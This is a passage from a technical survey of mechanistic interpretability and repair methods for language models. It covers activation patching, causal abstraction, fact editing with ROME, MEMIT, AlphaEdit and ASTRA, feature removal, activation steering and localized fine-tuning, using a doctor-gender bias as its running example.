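Researchers disagree about whether the first direction is an illusion. In the toy network, rotating the three hidden units makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal, so whether a direction counts as "unused" depends on the choice of axes. Those who call it an illusion reply that the equivalent rotation in a real transformer would have to mix a feed-forward block's neurons with the residual stream, which are different components. Others defend such directions because they still let people predict and control the model. That may be enough for steering, but it is a poor basis for saying where the original failure comes from.

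Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general explanation. They prove that when someone splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole:

effect of the direction + effect of the rest ≈ effect of the whole activation

Patching a direction can therefore change the output more than patching the whole activation only if the rest of the activation moves the output the opposite way. In the feed-forward block, the rest must have moved it back by roughly 55 percentage points. Training favours such directions when it keeps rewarding a larger effect. In one small model that completed a film review, a trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the full replacement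 instead, and this removed most of the excess across 14 models. An engineer who has trained a direction should also patch the whole activation at the same place and, if the direction has a much larger effect, treat the excess as a product of the training.

### Choosing how to disable the parts

A circuit's score also depends on details of the test. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two had used the same method. The studies differed in the size of the parts, in whether the researchers disabled components or connections, in the token positions they covered and in the replacement values. The researchers who found GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing names defined it by its connections but tested it by disabling whole components. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices on published circuits, apparently minor changes changed the scores a lot.

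The replacement value determines what information the test removes. Suppose the engineer replaces head A's activation with its average over prompts about doctors, lawyers and pilots. If the head signals "a job that men usually do", that signal is much the same for all three jobs, so the average preserves it and the head looks unnecessary. An average over a wider range of jobs would remove more of the signal. Both results can be correct, since the two tests remove different information. The engineer should choose a replacement that removes the suspected cause of the failure, then repeat the test with another reasonable replacement.

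### Matching a network to an algorithm

Disabling parts shows whether they matter, but leaves open what they compute. The theory of causal abstraction provides a way to test a proposed algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a puzzle about two pairs of shapes. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for it has two intermediate variables:

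B₁ = do the first two shapes match?

B₂ = do the last two shapes match?

answer = is B₁ equal to B₂?

To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher does the following:

1. Map B₁ and B₂ to parts of the network.
2. Run the network and the algorithm on circle, circle, star, moon. B₁ is yes, B₂ is no, and the answer is no.
3. Run both on a second input, circle, square, star, star, for which B₁ is no.
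4. Go back to the first input and copy in the second run's B₁, both in the algorithm and in the matching part of the network. In the algorithm, B₁ and B₂ are now both no, so the answer becomes yes.
5. Check whether the network's answer also becomes yes.

The share of such swaps on which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. For a perfect match, this equation holds for every intervention i that the mapping covers:

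τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Here ω turns an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Researchers found that a network trained on the puzzle matched this algorithm, but no group of neurons corresponded to B₁. They had to rotate the space of activations to find directions that did.

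Allowing more complicated mappings than rotations makes the test too easy. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, with no limit on the mapping, nearly any large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. For example, a circuit could compute the final answer from all four shapes in one step and separately record whether the first two match, without ever comparing the last two on their own. Someone could still define B₂ as "the record agrees with the answer", and this would always have the right value. But changing B₁ alone would then require rewriting the rule that computes the answer, instead of just overwriting a number.

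Geiger and colleagues accept even contrived mappings as implementations, because people can use them to control the system. They think it would be hard to ask more of an explanation that only had to cover one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But people usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after more training. A child who really compares the last two shapes should also manage the puzzle with up and down arrows, and a contrived mapping gives no reason to expect that. On this view, an algorithm explains a network's behaviour to the extent that it predicts new cases, and simple mappings are preferable because they are more likely to follow how the network works. An engineer can apply the idea by fitting the mapping on some occupations and testing it on others.

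### Several explanations of one network

Stricter mappings still don't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own, and these had an average of about 536 consistent readings each as a set of logic gates. They also swapped values to test two algorithms: "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

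Larger networks had more explanations. As the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

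These tasks rule out few explanations because "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, whereas a language model's behaviour rules out far more. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may disappear in larger models, but argue that anyone who expects this has to show why. They also consider the view that having several explanations does no harm if each gives correct predictions and useful control. For a repair, that is true only if the explanations all lead to the same change.

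The contradictory mechanisms that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss come from studies of networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. An example of such a task is working out the result of reordering five cards in one way and then in another. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that neurons sort the elements into cosets, which are blocks of equal size, such as all the reorderings that put the ace first.

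Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) and compared it with the second by trying to prove the network's accuracy from each. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculated how far its logit for each right answer exceeds the others, and how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is too large for that difference to change the answer, the real network must also be right. A good explanation shortens the proof. For example, if a neuron responds identically to every element of a coset, only one element needs to be checked. Gaps in the coset explanation made such a proof difficult, whereas the new explanation gave useful guarantees for most of the trained networks. Proofs like this are infeasible for open-ended conversation,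 but an engineer can still look for a prompt on which two explanations predict different results.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation is useful for debugging only if a test could prove it wrong. They find that many features proposed as causes can't be tested this way. Changing the feature may alter several behaviours, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also influence the same behaviour, with nothing to show which is the real cause. They conclude that such a feature is more like a direction that happens to correlate with the failure than a faulty component. They ask for a part that stays the same across contexts, effects that people can predict, and clear criteria for success.

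Lee and colleagues give an example close to the doctor failure. A model translating "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a gender, and researchers find a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el". If all the doctors in the researchers' examples are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "man". The model would be inferring gender from the job in the first case, but only tracking a man mentioned in the text in the second. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and male bakers would show which it represents. Lee and colleagues also cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

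Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between showing that a part matters and showing what role it plays. To establish the role, they recommend stating the operation the part supposedly performs, then working out which later activations should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same. Suppose the engineer thinks head A passes on which gender usually does a job, while a colleague thinks it signals well-paid work. If the engineer is right, disabling the head should lower D for "mechanic" and raise it for "nurse". If the colleague is right, disabling it should have little effect on D for either job.

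The engineer should write down such predictions, including the size of effect that would count as success, before testing them on the prompts set aside at the start. Otherwise, they can easily explain away a failed prediction by adding an exception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning that small changes either worsen their fit to the evidence or add complexity without enough gain in accuracy. If the explanation of head A needs separate special rules for nurses and pilots, it is probably wrong.

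### The minimum evidence before a repair

Before acting on a localisation, an engineer should have at least this evidence:

1. Disabling the parts removes most of the failure on prompts that played no role in the search, and does so for each kind of prompt.
2. Disabling random parts of the same number and type has much less effect.
3. The result holds with a second reasonable replacement value.
4. If the located part is a direction, its effect is not much larger than that of patching the whole activation.
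5. With the parts disabled, a new search finds no other route that still causes the failure.
6. The explanation has correctly predicted a new result that a plausible rival got wrong.

Sandoval's transplant of the layer 10 heads would fail the first requirement because it corrected only one of the two pairs of numbers that produced the error. The list omits a high sufficiency score and proof that no other explanation fits, because a repair can work without either. An engineer could also try steering briefly with less evidence than a permanent change to the weights would need, because steering is easy to undo.

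## Editing weights at the located parts

Even if heads A and B pass all six checks, their weights may not be the best ones to change to repair the doctor failure permanently. The checks overwrote activations one prompt at a time, whereas a weight change affects every prompt the model receives afterward. Researchers have studied this question mostly by editing facts that models have learned, and much of that work builds on ROME, a method from 2022.

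### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose next token should be "Seattle". They searched for the activations responsible using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. They added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". They then restored activations from the normal run one at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" each one recovered.

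Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring the outputs of several adjacent feed-forward blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while doing the same with attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention heads later copy it to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

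ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token. The value is Wk, the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME leaves the key alone and changes the value it retrieves:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

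- Ŵ is the edited matrix.
- k\* is the key for "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with those words.
- v\* is the value that makes the model answer "Paris". Gradient descent finds it by raising the probability of "Paris" while keeping the predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text, so it records which neurons tend to be active together. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
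- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the block's output moves in the same direction, v\* − Wk\*, but only by this fraction of the distance:

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The fraction should be close to zero for most unrelated subjects. Of all the matrices that turn k\* into v\*, the one given by the formula changes the outputs for the Wikipedia keys least. When the denominator is tiny, the resulting edit can badly damage the model. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single edit placing China in Antarctica raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity fiftyfold.

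Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL. After the edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which should not change, it still favored the right answer 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before the edits. Fine-tuning a single layer scored 87.9 and 40.4 percent, respectively. ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts best when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had correctly located where the model stores facts.

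### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. It adds this matrix to W:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, and R holds the differences between the values the engineer wants and the values W currently gives. C₀ is a scaled version of C, and a larger scale protects existing knowledge more strongly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimise the same objective, except that ROME requires each new key to give exactly its new value, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 percent of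 the time, compared with 21.0 percent when the same edits were made one after another with ROME.

AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), tries to protect existing knowledge completely. It multiplies the update by a matrix P, chosen so that the result has no effect on K₀, the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The protection is approximate because P does not account for directions that those keys use only weakly. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, the model favored the new answer in 98.9 percent of cases, compared with 65.7 percent with MEMIT. On similar subjects, it still favored the right answer 67.9 percent of the time, compared with 51.6 percent with MEMIT and 89.5 percent for the unedited model. AlphaEdit therefore reduced but did not remove the gradual damage that *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*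 (2024) had reported for the earlier methods.

### Whether tracing predicts the best layer

All three methods rely on causal tracing to justify editing feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers. The evidence that tracing picks good layers to edit came from averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing also picks good layers for individual facts. If it does, and tracing locates one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, then editing layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

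They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The correlation between the tracing effect and the score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

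ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, other measures of success and other editing methods. They also tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance in editing success on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that copied its set-up, where the model had to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

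Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. Consistent with this, Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give Elon Musk's birthplace as Germany, then converted the residual stream into token scores after each layer. "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. In the unedited model, nothing related to South Africa entered the top ten before layer 39. The edit seems to have added an earlier source of the answer instead of revising the original one, though this is a single case.

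Hase and colleagues conclude that where a model carries a fact and where an engineer can best change it are different questions. They don't dismiss tracing, which drew attention to the subject's last token, a better place to edit than other tokens. The traced location can also depend on the prompt's wording. Benz and colleagues traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20 of GPT-2 XL, depending on which of three versions of the prompt they used.

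Later work mostly supports this conclusion. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited every fact at every layer in three models. Using one well-chosen layer for all facts usually worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each. The largest gaps were on a set of biographies. On that set, in Gemma3-12B, the best layer for each item scored 0.930, the best single layer 0.854, and the layer chosen by tracing 0.682. Datta and colleagues also developed a quicker way to choose a layer, which compares the gradients for the old answer with those for the new one. In GPT-2 XL, this method beat tracing by about 2 percent on average, and tracing beat a random choice.

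*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing and editing success ranked the layers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers where tracing found little. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream was not simply a tracing error, and an engineer can't rule out such a mismatch by comparing localisation methods.

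Some results are more favourable to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and words with larger tracing effects, though it compares a few configurations rather than individual facts. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares edits to Gemma3 at the traced layers with edits in the last three layers. Their success rates were similar, at 95.2 and 94.8 percent, but edits at the traced layers scored higher on a more demanding test of generalisation, 75.0 against 70.9.

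Tracing is therefore a reasonable way to pick a region to try. To choose a layer within that region, an engineer can make the edit at each layer on a small sample and compare the results, as Park and Jo did with 500 facts.

### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Researchers also often change a suspected component and, if the behaviour changes as expected, count this as evidence that the component is responsible. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this argument in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

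They first repeated an earlier experiment, using probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then added to each head the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of answer, which made the model more truthful. The same procedure worked much less well on random sets of 16 heads and often had no noticeable effect, so the chosen heads seemed special.

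Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple edit with the best one they could find by training a small change to only the chosen heads. This worked about as well as training the attention layers throughout the model, but it often worked just as well on the random heads. They also trained edits on 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these edits matched the full training, though none of those five heads had stood out in the probe test.

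A trained edit can therefore make a head produce a behaviour it had nothing to do with before. The edit's success shows that the head can influence the answer, but not that it was responsible for the original behaviour. Success reveals less when the edit has more freedom. Disabling a component is less open to this objection because nothing is trained. The experiment covers only one behaviour in one fairly old model, but one clear case is enough to show that the argument can fail.

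Researchers also can't confirm a location by checking it against a second attribution method. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that this is circular, since it measures only whether the two methods agree. The paper instead chooses which weights will store a piece of information before the model is trained on it, so later searches can be checked against a known answer.

### Outdated code and the neurons that can carry a patch

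The studies above mostly concern short facts. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, studied a practical failure in long answers. When a new version of a software library removes a parameter from a function, a model that learned the old version still passes it, and the code fails. For example, Python's `wait_for` function no longer accepts the `loop` parameter, but where the correct code closes the bracket, the model writes a comma and then adds `loop`.

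Their repair method, ASTRA, changes neurons' write vectors. A neuron's write vector w is its column of W, the vector that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation k. The method first runs the model on the correct code and finds the failing tokens, where the right token does not lead its strongest competitor by at least 5 logits. It scores each neuron by how strongly it affects those leads:

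score = Σ |k (c · w) / s|, summed over the failing tokens

Here c is the direction in the residual stream that favours the right token over its competitor, and the final normalisation divides the stream by s. ASTRA keeps the quarter of the layers with the highest total scores, then the highest-scoring neurons within those layers.

To calculate the patch, it solves one equation for each failing token t:

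Σ_u A_tu λ_u = γ_t, where A_tu = (c_t · d_u)(1/s_t) Σ_j D_j k_jt k_ju

γ_t is the right token's logit shortfall at t, and λ_u is the strength of the correction for failing token u. The direction d_u favours the right token at u while disturbing the other logits as little as possible, and is scaled so that c_u · d_u = 1. D_j is smaller for neurons that are often active on unrelated prompts, and the last sum covers all the chosen neurons. A_tu is therefore the effect of correcting token u on token t. Neuron j's write vector then changes by D_j Σ_u λ_u k_ju d_u.

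With one neuron and one failing token, the calculation is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comma leads the closing bracket by 1 logit. The bracket needs a lead of 5, so γ = 6. Let k = 2, s = 2, D = 1 and c · w = −0.5. Then:

score = |2 × (−0.5) / 2| = 0.5

A = 1 × (1/2) × 1 × 2 × 2 = 2

λ = 6 / 2 = 3

change in w = 1 × 3 × 2 × d = 6d

Adding 6d to the write vector raises the bracket's lead by 2 × 6 / 2 = 6 logits, as required. In the real model, the edit also changes what later layers compute, so ASTRA repeats the calculation on the patched model up to ten times.

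The current write vector affects the score but not the patch. If c · w were 3 instead of −0.5, the score would be six times as high, but the neuron would need the same change, 6d. If k were 4, the score would double and the change would shrink to 3d. So the neurons that contribute most to the current output are not the same as those that can most easily correct it, although both must be active.

Gu and colleagues measured the difference by calculating a patch that could change every neuron in the selected layers, then listing the neurons that contributed most to it. They compared this list with an equally long list of the neurons that scored highest for the failure. The overlap, meaning the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.15 to 0.20 across three models and two programming languages, and did not exceed 0.29 in any of the 1,332 samples. At those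 averages, two lists of 100 neurons would share about 26 to 33. Unrelated lists would have an overlap of about 0.02.

The neurons also need different changes. The average cosine between their patches was at most 0.009 in absolute value, so the patches were almost perpendicular. A method that pushes all the chosen neurons in one direction can't reproduce these patches.

Despite these figures, the neurons blamed for a failure may sometimes be the best ones to edit. The list of neurons best suited to a patch comes from the same equations that ASTRA uses, and Gu and colleagues say that it is not a ground truth. The blame score measures a neuron's direct contribution to the output, not the effect of disabling it. Patches can also succeed on many different sets of neurons. Even with the low overlap, ASTRA selects neurons by blame score and repairs more failures than competing methods.

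The tests used 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks. For each task, the repair method received a description of the new interface, a rephrased version of the task and a correct solution. The repaired model then had to solve the original task without the description. STAR is an earlier method for patching neurons, and low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the model's answer passed all the tests, a measure called Pass@1:

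| Model and language | Unrepaired | AlphaEdit | STAR | Low-rank adaptation | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 7.4 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 7.7 | 40.2 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 6.2 | 26.4 | 45.2 | 11.6 | 77.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 17.4 | 31.2 | 39.7 | 23.5 | 61.9 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 37.1 | 57.8 | 64.0 | 52.4 | 90.8 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 20.3 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
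| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 32.5 | 62.9 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 82.8 |
| Average | 20.1 | 38.7 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 66.7 |

Pass@1 depended more on how ASTRA calculated the patch than on which neurons it chose. Correcting the failing tokens one at a time, instead of solving for all of them together, lowered Pass@1 by 34.2 points, because each correction partly undid earlier ones. Requiring a lead of 1 logit instead of 5 lowered it by 31.4 points. Choosing the neurons with either of two gradient-based scores lowered it by less (11.0 and 8.1 points), and on OxCoder-9B the choice of score made no significant difference.

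ASTRA never selected a layer in the first 58 percent of the network, whereas AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8. The score counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output, which favours late layers, so ASTRA's selections don't show that the models store their knowledge of libraries there.

The results also don't show how far a repair generalizes. The test task rewords the one used for the repair, and the same solution solves both. A model that passes may have learned that solution without learning to use the new interface in other programs. Gu and colleagues started each repair from the original weights, so they did not test whether hundreds of repairs can coexist in one model.

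### What a cause says about where to edit

If overwriting a component's activation removes a failure, then changing what the component outputs can remove it, at least on the prompts tested. But this doesn't show that the component is the only place to make the change, or the best one. ROME worked at nearly every layer of GPT-J, and the edits to random heads in Alpaca-7B show that a behaviour can be changed by editing a component with no apparent role in it.

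Even the claim that an engineer can repair the failure by changing the component's own weights needs more evidence. When patching head A, the engineer chooses which prompts to patch. New weights apply to every prompt, so the head has to distinguish the prompts from its input alone. If the head receives nearly the same input after "The doctor said that" whether or not an earlier sentence says the doctor is someone's father, no change to its weights can correct the case without that sentence and leave the other alone. The engineer should compare the head's inputs on the two kinds of prompt and, if they barely differ, look for another component that receives the missing information.

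To compare places, the engineer should also make the same kind of edit, with the same number of weights, at the located part, at a few other layers and at some random parts, then test each edit on new wordings and on prompts whose answers should not change. The size of each change is also worth recording. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the gradient-based scores did worst on OpenCoder-8B, where the neurons selected with those scores needed the largest changes, though the pattern was not consistent across models. ASTRA took an average of 2.7 seconds per repair, so trying several places can be quick.

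When edits at two places work equally well, there may still be a reason to prefer the one at the original cause. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the feed-forward blocks that look up a fact from the later components that extract it for the answer. It argues that if an edit changes only the extraction, the fact remains in the residual stream, where someone might find another way to extract it. In the doctor example, an edit near the output might correct "he" but leave the model describing the doctor's wife. The engineer should therefore also test both edits on prompts that would reveal the link between doctors and men through something other than the pronoun.

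## Removing, steering and retraining parts of the model

ROME and ASTRA work only when there is a correct answer, such as "Paris" or a closing bracket. The doctor failure has no such answer, because "he" and "she" are both acceptable and the fault is the model's bias toward one of them. For failures like this, an engineer can switch off the parts responsible, change the activations while the model runs, or retrain the model under restrictions based on what the search found.

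### Removing parts

An engineer can remove an attention head or a connection by making the ablation from the earlier tests permanent, using zero or an average over ordinary text as the replacement value. To remove an SAE feature with strength f and direction d, they subtract f × d from the activation and leave the rest unchanged.

The engineer can remove parts without knowing what they should have done instead, but needs to know that they cause the failure and that the model can do without them. The second condition is harder to meet. If head A passes on every kind of information about gender, removing it will also stop the model from using "he" after "My father is a doctor". SAE features are appealing targets for removal because many have narrower roles than a head.

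Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested feature removal in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using a method called SHIFT. They trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could not learn from the labels that it should predict profession rather than gender. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's profession only 61.9 percent of the time, but matched their gender 87.4 percent of the time.

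SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data. Here there were 67.
2. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to the task, using the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more or less likely.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still removed.

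The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant. One responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

They compared SHIFT with a classifier whose only inputs were how closely each biography's activations matched 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". They also picked the 55 features or 55 neurons with the most influence on gender, using the balanced labels, which are not available to SHIFT. The "worst group" is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession that the classifier labeled least accurately.

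| Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Keywords only | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

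A gender accuracy of 50 percent is no better than chance, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the dependence on gender. Retraining on the biased data then helped, presumably because the remaining features carried little information about gender. The researchers abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

Marks and colleagues already knew that gender was the unwanted signal when they judged for themselves which features SHIFT should remove. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that someone without this knowledge would have made the same choices, although they present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals that nobody has identified in advance. The experiment also used a classifier that only names a profession, a task that doesn't require information about gender. Removing the same 55 features from a chatbot could leave it unable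 to refer to people correctly.

Later work on a clinical model supports the idea that the choice of features matters. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked features during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. Blocking features that reflected artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of task-relevant features related to mortality made them worse. Even so, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes surgical repairs in general as "not yet fully practical".

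Removal can also fail because other components take over the removed part's function, as McGrath and colleagues found when they disabled whole layers. The engineer then has to remove those components too, which increases the risk of side effects.

### Steering while the model runs

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes an activation h each time the model runs:

h′ = h + a·v

Here v is the steering direction, often the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it, and a is the strength. A negative a pushes the model away from the behaviour. The engineer needs to know a direction, a layer and a strength, but not which components produce the direction. If a is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

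An alternative is to project the direction out. If v has length 1, the formula is:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Suppose two activations have components of 5 and 1 along v. Steering with a = −3 changes these to 2 and −2, so the first keeps some of the property and the second now points the other way along v. Projection sets both to 0 and needs no strength setting, but it deletes the property even where the model was using it correctly.

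*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured how much projection reduces the separation between activations with and without a concept. The average reduction was 66.3 percent, while projecting out random directions had almost no effect. But the average excludes cases in which projection failed to reduce the separation. These included most of the concepts tested in GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, where projection frequently increased the separation.

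Sometimes the engineer can't find a usable direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) calls a trait "intractable" when the usual procedure yields no usable signal, for instance because the model refuses to write the examples meant to show the trait.

A more common problem is that steering affects every input. Conditional steering adds a detector, so that the model is steered only when it needs to be. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used this formula:

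h′ = h + g·a·v

The switch g is 1 when the activation h is similar enough to a second direction, c, and 0 otherwise. They measured similarity by comparing h with its projection onto c, which is equivalent to using the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. In practice, they also applied a nonlinear function to the projection, and at some layers the switch turns on when the similarity is low. They extracted c from 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless prompts, and v from examples of refusing and complying.

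With ordinary steering towards refusal, the models refused harmless requests too, such as one to name two countries that use the euro. With the detector, most of the added refusals were for harmful requests:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after (%) | Harmless requests refused, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
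| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

The test was fairly easy for the detector. The harmful prompts came from the same 45 categories used to build it, and the harmless prompts were everyday instructions rather than innocent questions that sound dangerous. In another experiment, the researchers made a model refuse everything outside one subject. This worked better for hate speech, which is quite distinct from the other subjects, than for legal opinions.

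For the doctor failure, a detector has an advantage over editing head A because it can read a different layer or token. It could therefore detect whether the text has already given the doctor's gender, even if that information doesn't reach head A. Newer methods replace on-off steering with finer control. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the steering strength to the input, and *GAPS* (2026) controls steering separately for each neuron at each step of generation.

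### Training only the parts involved

An engineer who knows where in the model a failure arises, but not what the weights there should be, can freeze the rest of the model and train that part on examples of the right behaviour.

*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that when removing an unwanted concept from an image generator, training only the top 5 percent of locations suppressed the concept better than training the full model. It also used 38.5 percent less memory and took 82.9 percent less time. Training only the top 1 percent did less harm to other images, but the unwanted concept began to reappear.

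Training only a few parts of a model to remove one concept can still affect others. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) trained only the neurons it had linked to a concept, in one case 34 neurons for 70 steps. Removing "dog" this way also made the model worse at drawing cats, but didn't affect less related concepts. The method therefore adds a penalty for changing other concepts.

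The located parts may not be the best ones to train either. In Asiaee's experiment on mathematics, training at the layers selected by patching worked less well than training at random layers. The choice of parts may also affect how well a repair lasts. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) found that concepts erased from an image model came back more weakly after fine-tuning if the erasure method had preserved a set of stable attention heads, though preserving more heads didn't always help.

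### Blocking an unwanted trait during fine-tuning

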